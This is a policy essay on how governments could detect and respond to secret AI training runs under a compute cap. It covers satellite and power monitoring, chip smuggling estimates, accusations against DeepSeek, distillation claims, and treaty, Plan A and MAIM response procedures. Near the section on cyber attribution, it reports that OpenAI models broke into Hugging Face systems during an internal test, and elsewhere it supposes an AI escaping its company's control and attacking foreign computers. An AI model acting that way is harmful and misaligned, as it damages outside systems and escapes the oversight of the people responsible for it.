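Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold for reliable satellite detection was about 10 megawatts. Satellites should therefore find the two largest clusters, but they could miss the one with 1,000 chips, which needs only a month. That size is realistic. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At 1.3 kilowatts each, those chips would draw about 2.7 megawatts. R1 did, however, take roughly four times the proposed limit.

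For a larger site, satellite images can show a new substation and rows of cooling units, and infrared sensors can pick up waste heat. But cryptocurrency miners and ordinary cloud companies also fill plain buildings with hot computers. At Al Kibar, analysts could rule out an oil-fired power station because the building had no turbines or power lines. Heavy power lines at a suspected data centre rule out much less, since many factories need them.

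Analysts could check their interpretation against electricity records, planning documents and equipment deliveries. If the state allowed a visit, inspectors could quickly tell AI chips from mining machines. A state could spread a training run across several sites, which would make each less conspicuous. American monitoring capabilities may still be immature, since the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute.

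### Training a model or serving its users

Confirming that a site is an AI data centre does not prove a violation, because companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why such technologies are hard to limit. If military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, monitors need more intrusive access to detect cheating. If the technology is also deeply integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy, that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

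AI chips do badly on both measures. Under a compute cap, monitors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computation, and satellite images show the same roof and cooling units either way. Electricity use might offer a clue, since a training run continues through the night, when customer demand usually falls. But permitted work can also keep electricity use steady overnight if a company runs other jobs in the quiet hours or serves customers in several time zones.

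Inspectors inside the building could learn more. Training a large model usually requires fast connections among thousands of chips, whereas answering a customer's question may need only a few chips. But training and serving customers overlap, because a model that learns by trial and error spends much of its training generating answers, similar to how it would for a customer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that monitors would need to check more than a model's total training compute or the split between training and serving.

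Ordinary demand could also explain a large programme of data centre building. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If he is right, China would build many data centres whether or not it had a secret training project.

Integration is a worse problem in the armed forces. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. A military data centre is easier to find than a drone's computer, but its owner may be just as reluctant to let a rival see what runs there.

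### Records from declared data centres

Inspectors at a declared site can compare what an operator claims to have run with what the machines did. *Article VII* of a draft treaty on the website of a book by two MIRI researchers lists possible methods, including cameras, on-site inspectors, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare their workloads, and the inspectorate could rerun some of them in its own facility.

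If a cluster used twice as much electricity as its declared work required, it probably did something else as well. The operator might have hidden a training run, but a job that crashed and restarted from an earlier point, a faulty meter, or badly written software could produce a similar excess. Even an honest rerun of the declared work may not match the original exactly, because chips can round numbers differently when they do the same sums in a different order. Inspectors would therefore have to set a tolerance, and one wide enough to avoid flagging honest operators would leave some room for cheating.

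Inspectors could rerun a random sample of jobs instead of all of them. If an operator falsely described one job in every thousand, a sample of 500 jobs would have a 39% chance of including at least one false description, and a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance. This requires a complete list of jobs, and the power and network measurements could reveal work that the operator left off it. None of these checks would cover a site that the state had not declared.

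### Informants and whistleblowers

An engineer who worked on a secret project could explain what the chips were for, which satellites and electricity meters cannot show. The UN paper lists whistleblower protections as a verification method, so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict their employer's claims. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will flood other channels with noise and disinformation.

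The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that one of them will talk. If 500 people worked on it and each had an independent 0.2% chance of informing outsiders in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. But a government would choose staff for their loyalty and threaten those who wavered, so the real chance could be much lower. Iraq employed many people in its nuclear programme before 1991, and outsiders still missed it.

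An informant may also be mistaken or lying. Engineers who know only their own part of a project could mistake a large permitted training run for a forbidden one. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented claims about mobile biological weapons labs that became part of the US case for invading Iraq in 2003. The best check is to look for details that the informant could not have learned from public sources, such as chip serial numbers or the date of a power failure, and compare them with other records.

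### An unexpectedly capable model

The first sign might sometimes be what the trained model can do. A company that supposedly had few chips could release a model as good as those of companies with many more, or hackers could begin finding software flaws that no publicly known system can find. Either would suggest undeclared training.

The developer might instead have found a better training method or copied another company's model. It could also have let the model compute for longer before answering, which improves answers without further training. Or it could have stolen a model, which would bring a sudden advance without a training run. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China had growing reasons to steal American models, algorithms and chips. One reason was that Anthropic had not released its Mythos model, so China could not test it without stealing it.

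A model's published files would not be enough to calculate how much compute was used to train it. The files show how many parameters the model has (the numbers that training adjusts), but the compute used also depends on how much text it learned from, which the files do not record. Investigators would need the developer's logs, and would have to check that these matched electricity use and chip purchases. A state that wanted to keep its project secret would probably not release the model anyway.

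### Plan A's estimates

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Under this agreement, called Plan A, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit.

*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city, and the companies' customer records would lead to most of the others. Scott Alexander helped write the scenario but does not speak for the project.

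The project's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the agreement, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Alexander's remaining 1.5% would be 3 million, slightly above that range.

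The supplement's median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. In the branch of the scenario that includes a secret project, the project has only about 500,000. One author thought that other states would very likely discover a project of that size, but was less sure of this than of the position in 2040. The scenario assumes that by then, reliable lie detectors and better ways to verify AI work would have made both sides very confident that no secret project existed.

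A covert project that escaped notice would still be slow. In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter who appears to be one of the authors wrote that such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the agreement. The commenter gave it around a 10% chance of reaching "TED-AI" (AI that outperforms top human experts) undetected before 2040, and saw a greater risk, about 50%, that the agreement would dissolve or seriously weaken by then.

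These figures come from a model of an agreement that nobody has tried, not from past cases. They also cover only *unambiguous* evidence. A state that left none might still leave ambiguous signs, such as a gap in its chip accounts, heat from a building or an engineer who seems nervous, and a government may have to act on those.

### What critics doubt about the estimates

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A would still require a great deal of trust. Each side would have to believe the other's initial declaration of chips and accept the same inspectors and standards of evidence. He also notes that the project's own assessment found that many of the necessary monitoring systems did not yet exist, although the scenario needs them to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years. His point about initial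 declarations is a strong objection to the 98.5% figure, because the percentage of chips traced means little if nobody knows the total.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a missile launch is a clear signal that radar stations can detect, whereas governments would have to learn that an AI project was dangerous from experts who disagree with each other.

Others think the AI Futures Project worries too much about secret projects. One commenter on its announcement preferred a plan that would dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. The commenter thought spies would then have more than a 70% chance of exposing a secret project. The commenter also believed that most chips fail after about five years of use, so a project that could not replace them would shrink. An AI Futures Project author replied that 100,000 hidden chips would matter more under that plan, because nobody else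 would have much compute.

The estimates also assume that compute will continue to limit progress. If researchers found a way to train dangerous models on far fewer chips, the untraced share would matter much more. One author thought such a discovery unlikely because people had tried for years, without success, to build more brain-like systems.

### Chips smuggled to China

Monitors would start with incomplete records of where AI chips are, because smugglers have taken many advanced chips to China despite US export restrictions in place since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median would be about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's.

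Epoch AI, a research organisation, reached this figure in two ways. First, it listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025 that somebody had diverted chips on their way to a lawful buyer. The allegations covered about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of them in two cases. In one, American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although the indictment explicitly claimed only that $510 million worth had reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

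The researchers reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The increase depends on their guess that about 25% of diverted compute had been detected. They based this partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and thought the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. (A footnote gives the upper figure as 60%.) If 100,000 diverted chips have been detected, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

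They based the second estimate on journalists' reports, multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling from about 200 to 12,000 chips. They added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling.

| Method | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
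| Resale market | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

It is somewhat reassuring that the two methods agree, but the combined range may be too narrow. Epoch AI blended random draws from both estimates, so errors in one can partly cancel errors in the other. The errors would not cancel if both methods were wrong in the same direction, for instance because journalists and prosecutors had missed the same large smuggler.

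Two other estimates provide less independent support than they seem to. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from that work. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk also started from the think tank's figure to reach his total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

### What the range would mean for a declaration

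An AI agreement would probably begin with each state declaring its chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Smuggled chips bring the total to between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If China had declared 1.5 million, it might have left out almost none or as many as 1.3 million. In a single cluster running at 40% of capacity, 1.3 million undeclared H100-equivalents could reach the proposed training limit in about half an hour.

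China could unknowingly submit a wrong declaration. Selling these chips inside China is legal, so thousands of them have passed through brokers to private buyers, and Beijing may not know how many there are or who has them. The buyers might also hide them from the government because they fear losing them or facing American sanctions. If inspectors later found 50,000 undeclared chips in a company's warehouse, they would have to work out whether the state had hidden them or failed to count them.

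Smuggling is also weak evidence of secret training. A smuggler breaks American export law, but China has not promised to obey that law, and smuggled chips may be working openly in a well-known data centre. This is partly why Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute, 3% of the world's total, can be higher than the AI Futures Project's estimate of the most a state could hide, about 1.4%. The total is also growing quickly, so 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 0.3% of the 200 million that the scenario assumes for 2029.

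Neither number includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and monitors who counted only the chips inside China would miss them too.

### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's R1 surprised many people in early 2025 because it came close to the best American models even though the company claimed to have used few chips. Some American officials suspected the company had used more or better chips than it admitted. In June 2025 one official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to evade export controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

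Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can train one model on lawful chips and also own banned ones. DeepSeek later acknowledged it also had some A100s, an older restricted chip, and had used them for preparatory work. But a company that bought such chips before the restrictions began broke no rule, so possession proves little without a purchase date.

IFP's *The H20 Problem* argued instead that the cluster used to train V3 was "likely in breach" of American rules on supercomputers. Those rules restrict chips according to the size of the machine they go into, so a buyer can break them with chips that are lawful on their own. IFP favours tighter export controls. Its case depends on how the chips were connected and housed, which outsiders have not been able to inspect.

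In February 2026, a senior American official made a similar accusation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which the United States had also barred from China. The official would not say how the government got its information. As with Russia's missile, the evidence may be good, but other countries could not check it.

### Copying a model by questioning it

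That same month, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each complained that others had been copying their models through distillation, in which a developer sends another model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but many forbid customers from using their models' answers to build a rival.

OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a memo to a House committee. Google described attempts to extract the reasoning of its Gemini model, including one that used more than 100,000 questions, but did not say who was responsible. Anthropic was the most specific, accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

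DeepSeek had already denied an earlier version of the charge. In 2025 it told the scientists reviewing its paper on R1 that it had not deliberately trained the model on OpenAI's answers. It conceded that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some text written by AI. Training on such text could explain why a model sometimes resembles a rival company's model, or even identifies itself as that model, so these resemblances are weak evidence of deliberate copying.

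The American companies can see the questions, payment details and network addresses behind suspicious accounts, so their claims deserve some weight. But they published only conclusions and totals, without the full records outsiders would need to identify the account holders. They also compete with the companies they accused. Three companies reporting similar behaviour makes it more likely that distillation is widespread, but does not confirm any particular charge against DeepSeek. IFP has urged American agencies to help companies counter distillation, which would give investigators access to evidence from more than one company.

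Under a compute cap, a charge of distillation could even help the accused. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), training a model like V3 on all of them would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP by a common rule of thumb. That is less than 1% of the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. A developer suspected of a huge secret training run could therefore attribute its progress to distillation, which would not by itself breach the cap. To test that defence, investigators would need records from the American companies as well as from the accused.

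## What do proposals for AI limits say should follow a suspicion?

In 2026, a government that suspected a rival of secretly training a dangerous model could complain, spy or make threats, but no agreement would let it demand an inspection. Proposals for AI limits differ on what such a government should be able to do. Scher and colleagues propose taking the suspicion to a council run by the United States and China. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, each country could look inside the other's data centres and make sure its newest chips were destroyed if the deal collapsed. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, expect states to sabotage threatening projects without any treaty.

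### Questions and inspections

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 lets any party raise a concern about another. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The drafters think even five days may be too long. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state that raised the concern can go to the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council can ask its technical staff for more documents, hold closed sessions with experts or order a challenge inspection.

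An inspection requires "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. Once the Council orders one, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, since a lorry could remove many chips. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, who may report only what concerns the agreement.

If the accused state took all the time it was allowed, inspectors would enter about six days after the first question, not counting the time the Council took to decide. In six days, the hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s from the earlier examples could reach the training limit twice. A party can save five days by requesting an inspection without asking for an explanation first.

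The draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. In the earlier example of 1,000 monitored sites, a method with a 1% false-alarm rate flagged about eleven, so inspectors could visit them all. At a 3% rate, it would flag about 30 innocent sites, and inspectors would have to skip some of the flagged sites. A cheating state could make this worse by putting up empty buildings that look suspicious.

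### A veto for the accused

The Executive Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to agree to inspect a site in Brazil, and China could block an inspection of a site on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents an accused state from blocking its own inspection by denying it a vote.

Scher and colleagues gave the two countries this power because no AI agreement would work without them, and because a small council can act quickly. They expect each country to run its own verification effort through its intelligence services as well as relying on the Council. The technical staff would also have to pass everything they learned to both countries. That would help the two governments form their own judgements, but it would not give anyone access to a building that either government wanted to keep closed.

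### Protecting informants

The draft protects anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation, including employees, officials, suppliers and their families. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or threaten them, and confidentiality agreements cannot be used to silence them. Other parties must offer them asylum and help them travel safely. The drafters considered paying informants too, but thought states might see this as bribing their citizens to betray them.

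Because asylum is also a reward, it could attract people with invented stories like Curveball's. It is probably still worth offering, as long as investigators check an informant's story before acting on it.

A harder problem is that the technical staff must protect an informant's identity while giving the American and Chinese governments all the information the staff receive. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project, Beijing would be entitled to the report. Even without a name, the report might identify the engineer through details that only a few people knew. It would also warn Beijing that someone suspected the site. Punishing the engineer would be a violation, but the Council could not act on it without China's vote.

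### Protective actions

Article XII of the draft lets a party take "protective actions" if it has "credible evidence" that a state or group is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on data centres. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any action must be proportionate, and the party must publicly state what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

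A party does not need the Council's permission for any of these measures. China could veto an inspection of a Chinese data centre but not an American strike on it. A rival that could not get inspectors in would have more reason to use measures that need no vote, including force.

Scher and colleagues' draft does not define "credible", and it uses the word for both the evidence that justifies a visit and the evidence that justifies an attack, although an attack should require much more. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should make an attack harder to justify, but the attacking state judges for itself whether it has met that requirement. The draft is presented as an illustration and leaves many details to later annexes, so negotiators could add a separate standard for attacks.

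The draft is clearer about how to judge the purpose of a violation. The parties must assume that unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, however small the excess. A government that discovers an illegal training run by one of its own companies must report and stop it, which gives the government a way to show that it was not behind the run.

If a protective action turns out to be a mistake, the Council can review it and call for sanctions or other measures against the state that took it. But the United States or China could veto any measure against itself, and Article XII does not provide for compensation. The promise not to retaliate would also be fragile, because a wrongly attacked state would deny that the attack met the conditions.

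Scher and colleagues base protective actions on the right of self-defence and apply them to countries outside the agreement too. Members could consent to such actions in advance, but a treaty cannot remove the legal protection of a country that never signed it. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents: Stuxnet, a computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. They acknowledge that precedents show only that governments can take such actions. A year after the 2025 strikes, inspectors did not know where Iran's enriched uranium was.

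Their main defence is that states will act against a grave danger whatever a treaty says. Writing the threat of force into the treaty makes it clearer to a potential violator and lets the parties add safeguards against abuse. That is a good reason to regulate force, but it does not explain why an inspection should be harder to authorise than an attack.

### Mutual inspection in Plan A

*Introducing Plan A* describes a plan under which each country's auditors would already be in the other's licensed data centres and chip factories. A suspicion about one of these sites might therefore be quick to settle.

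Plan A would have no global regulator to rule on a dispute. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, each country regulates its own companies while the others verify what they are doing. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, defends the lack of a central body on the grounds that, if AI research is open, governments can see each other's regulations and negotiate until they match. This may work for writing rules, but it helps less when two governments disagree about what is inside an unlicensed building.

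Openness would also help cheats. The same author estimates that secret projects could use about 38% of all AI progress if companies had to publish their training code and algorithms, compared with 7% if everyone guarded them closely. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader suggested keeping advanced research secret from the public but placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and vice versa. Another replied that if the laboratories discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and could secretly use it.

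### Chips within a rival's reach

Plan A lets both countries keep adding chips during the slowdown. Kokotajlo warns that if the deal then collapsed, they could race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as if they had never stopped racing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that how much this matters depends on the risk of extinction without a deal. A faster race could add little to a 99% risk but a lot to a 10% risk.

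The plan calls for "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could defend its chips there, so if the deal broke down, each would destroy its own chips on leaving to stop the other from taking them. Each country could also hold kill switches for the other's chips. Both would keep an agreed reserve of chips elsewhere, in "cold storage", so that a breakdown would return them to roughly the balance of power before the deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* raises the concern that if the sites were further from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, or not bother to destroy them.

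This arrangement is better suited to breakout than to sneakout. A state that left openly would lose its new chips, but a secret project's chips would be elsewhere and would survive. Suppose the world had 2 billion H100-equivalents and the two governments destroyed all but 200 million. A hidden project with 1 million would go from 0.05% of the world's compute to 0.5%, so the punishment would have made it relatively stronger, though still small.

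Destroying the chips is also too drastic a response to weak evidence, since it would end the deal and the accuser would probably lose its own new chips. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a more gradual approach. An international organisation would host most advanced computing and could cut off a suspect's access. States could go further by using collective off-switches or, in extreme cases, intervening alone. Restoring access after a mistake would be fairly easy, but cutting it off would not stop a project that had its own chips.

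### Whether a secret project would be worth the risk

The AI Futures Project estimated that a secret project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of staying undetected and winning, and concluded that it would not be worth trying. A reader objected that China would benefit even if its project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. That could explain why China would sign, but China would get the same benefit without cheating.

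A secret project with little chance of success may still be worth trying if the government would lose little by failing. Suppose success would be worth 100 to the government, the chance of success is 5%, and the project costs 2 to run. The expected gain is 3, so if the chance of being caught is 60%, the penalty must be greater than 5 to deter the government. A low chance of success is therefore not enough to deter it without a penalty that the other side would actually impose. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" in its modelling of secret projects and suggests looking for more ways to deter them.

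### Sabotage without a treaty

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. The rivals might secretly degrade the state's training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter attack by threatening to retaliate. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. *5 Plan A scenarios* treats it as an alternative to Plan A, under which each side would accept that the other may act against apparent steps towards superintelligence.

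Under MAIM, each government would judge the evidence for itself and would not have to reveal its sources or persuade allies. Quiet sabotage might also do less harm than an air strike if the suspicion was wrong. An innocent developer might lose a few weeks of computation and blame a software fault. But a state that doesn't know it is suspected cannot rebut the suspicion, so the saboteur might never learn of its mistake.

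The main objection to MAIM is that rivals may not be able to see the projects they are supposed to sabotage. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack it can hardly miss, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds. It must find the project, estimate how far along it is, and distinguish a bid for dominance from a company's next product. Its threat does not deter if it cannot find the project, and if it mistakes an ordinary project for a bid for dominance, it attacks a state that was doing nothing unusual.

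The ease of sabotage does not resolve this, because a rival can sabotage only the projects it has already found. Defenders of MAIM could reply that big projects employ many people and use computer networks, so spies may learn much that satellites cannot detect. This is plausible for the large commercial data centres of 2026, but less so for a small military site with carefully chosen staff. Without an agreed limit, a developer also cannot know which training run would provoke an attack.

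The approaches compare as follows:

| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Plan A | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may raise a suspicion | Any party | Either government | Any state, for itself |
| Evidence needed | "Credible" information for an inspection, "credible" evidence for force | Each government decides | Each government decides |
| Who decides on a response | United States and China jointly on inspections, the acting state on force | Each government | The state that feels threatened |
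| Access to sites | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision | Standing access to licensed data centres | None |
| Possible responses | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage or force | Destruction of new chips if the deal collapses | Covert sabotage to air strikes |
| Correcting a mistake | Council review afterwards, subject to veto | Both sides keep reserve chips | No procedure |

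### Monitoring and political will

Governments may not want an agreement even if better monitoring can show them whether a rival is complying. Friedman argues that governments that shared a fear of AI would still have to settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the military. Washington might reject Plan A because it would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as an attempt to hold China back.

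*Introducing Plan A* argues that a tie in the AI race would suit China because it is behind, and that the United States might accept one if a series of alarming AI advances convinced it that it was losing control. Its author, Scott Alexander, adds that major political change happens in crises, when governments reach for whatever plan is ready. This explains China's interest better than America's. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

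Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk of human extinction would be enough to persuade leaders who believed in it, and that states could start with small steps to build confidence.

Political will would matter just as much after the parties signed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a roughly 20% risk that a secret project would overtake the deal or come close enough to force the other side to act. A colleague of its author puts the risk of the deal breaking down or seriously weakening at 50%. The two risks are connected, because a suspicion that nobody could settle might bring down the agreement.

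### The US-China channel and dialogue

In late 2026, the United States and China had a dialogue and a planned incident channel, which were much more modest than these proposals. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither the dialogue nor the channel checks compliance with a limit on AI development, because the two countries have not agreed on one.

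An incident channel could still help with some suspicions. If an AI system escaped a company's control and attacked computers abroad, a prompt warning could keep the victim from mistaking the attack for a deliberate one by the other government. But the state where the incident began would have to be willing to report it, and a state with a secret training project would not report the project. A worried government could use the channel or the dialogue to ask about a suspicious data centre, but it would have no agreed limit to cite and no right to inspect the site if the answer was unconvincing.

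Scher and colleagues would begin their staged approach with confidence-building and transparency measures, so the dialogue could be an early step towards an agreement. Kokotajlo now favours having the United States regulate its own companies first instead, and then invite China to match it. He thinks this would slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress.

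## How would false alarms and disputed attribution shape the response to suspected AI training?

Suppose the United States and China had agreed to the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, and American analysts noticed a large, undeclared building in western China giving off a lot of heat. To respond sensibly, Washington would need to know whether the computers were training a model and, if so, whether the run exceeded the limit. It would also need to know who was running it and on whose orders. If the first sign had been an unexpectedly capable model, Washington would also have to find out whether the developer had trained that model or stolen it.

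No government has yet had to answer these questions about a secret training run, so any account of how one would do so is an inference from older cases, draft treaties and hypothetical figures.

### Five questions and their evidence

| Question | Evidence that would help | What could mislead the accuser |
|---|---|---|
| Was it training? | Traffic between chips, records of the work, a visit inside | A data centre that serves customers |
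| Did it exceed the limit? | The number of chips, their running time and how hard they worked | A wrong guess about how much capacity was in use |
| Who ran it? | Ownership papers, payments, login records, staff | A tenant who rents the chips from their owner |
| Who ordered it? | Intercepted messages, budgets, an informant | A company or official acting alone |
| Did the developer train the model or steal it? | Training logs, signs of a break-in, a comparison of the two models | Distillation, or a better training method |

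A state can be confident that a violation occurred but much less sure who ordered it. Suppose American analysts are 95% sure that the building is being used to train a model and, if it is, 95% sure that the run exceeds the limit. If there is a violation, they are 90% sure which company is responsible, and if they have the right company, they are 60% sure that Beijing gave the order. The probability of a violation is then about 90%, but the probability that Beijing ordered this company to commit one is only about 49%. The United States would have good grounds for demanding a shutdown of the site, but much weaker grounds for punishing China as though the run were government policy.

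A treaty could make it less important who ordered a training run by holding each state responsible for any run on its territory. The International Court of Justice did something similar when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines, without establishing who had laid them. Such a rule would settle who must stop the run, but other governments would still want to know whether Beijing had meant to cheat, because that affects whether they can trust its other promises.

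If a state had stolen a rival's model, the charge would be different, because the state might never have exceeded a compute cap. Investigators with access to both models could compare their weights. A plain copy would match exactly, and a copy with further training would probably still be close to the original. But both states would have to let someone examine one of their most valuable secrets.

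### What cyberattack investigators have learned

Governments have had more practice at attributing cyberattacks. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the work into three levels. Technical analysts study how the intruders got in. Operational analysts reconstruct the attack and build a profile of the attacker. Senior officials and analysts then judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually increases from the first level to the last, because traces in a computer may show how an intruder entered but seldom show the motive.

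Investigators therefore need other sources to identify a government. In 1998 American authorities discovered that foreign spies had broken into computers at the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, in a campaign they called Moonlight Maze. The FBI was overwhelmed at first. Military investigators then combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old satellite images of suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan report that these other sources let investigators attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

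One person's carelessness can also link an operation to an organisation. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online name "cpyy" to a man who had posted pictures of his office in a public photo album. Details in them matched the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. An engineer on a secret training project could make a similar mistake, though a photograph of an office would not show how much computation the project had used.

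Secret training would probably leave fewer traces for outsiders than a cyberattack does. Hackers enter somebody else's network, so the victim can study what they leave behind. Nearly all the records of a training run are in the suspect's own building, so outsiders may not even know whether any training took place until inspectors get in. Naming the operator might be easier than after a cyberattack, since a data centre has an address, an owner and an electricity supplier. That advantage disappears if the owner rents the chips to customers who connect from abroad.

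Investigators may also blame the culprit they expect. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who discover that local Shia activists carried out a cyberattack and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran ordered it. American officials who traced a forbidden training run to a Chinese company could likewise assume that Beijing ordered it. Sometimes no hostile state is involved. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible, and that five days later OpenAI announced its own models had done it during an internal test.

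Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attributing cyber attacks and that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity, although the process remains tedious. Good attribution takes time and skilled people, and longer when the opponent is careful. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events may move faster than the investigation, and that governments decide for themselves when an attribution is good enough to act on.

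### Ninety days

The length of a training run limits how long governments have to respond. A hidden cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the secret project in the AI Futures Project's scenario, would pass the proposed limit in under an hour and a half at 40% of capacity. In 90 days it would perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 1,500 times the limit. No procedure could prevent a violation at that speed, so governments could only hope to interrupt the run before it produced a finished model.

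Half a million H100s would draw about 650 megawatts. If they were all in one place, satellites ought to find the building, and states would argue about what the chips were doing.

In the timetable below, the times marked "draft" come from the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, and the others are assumptions:

| Step | Time needed | Finished on day | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
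| Analysts notice the site | 30 days (assumed) | 30 | 33% |
| They consider other explanations | 14 days (assumed) | 44 | 49% |
| The accused state explains itself | 5 days (draft) | 49 | 54% |
| The Council votes for an inspection | 7 days (assumed) | 56 | 62% |
| Inspectors enter | 1 day (draft) | 57 | 63% |
| They examine the chips and records | 14 days (assumed) | 71 | 79% |
| The Council votes on a response | 7 days (assumed) | 78 | 87% |

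All the steps fit within the training run, with 12 days left to carry out the response. But if analysts needed 60 days to notice the site, inspectors would enter on day 87 and the Council would choose a response on day 108, after the run ended. The Chemical Weapons Convention's deadlines would also be too long. If the accuser first asked the accused state directly, then asked again through the Executive Council, and inspectors waited the full five days for access, the vote would come on about day 91.

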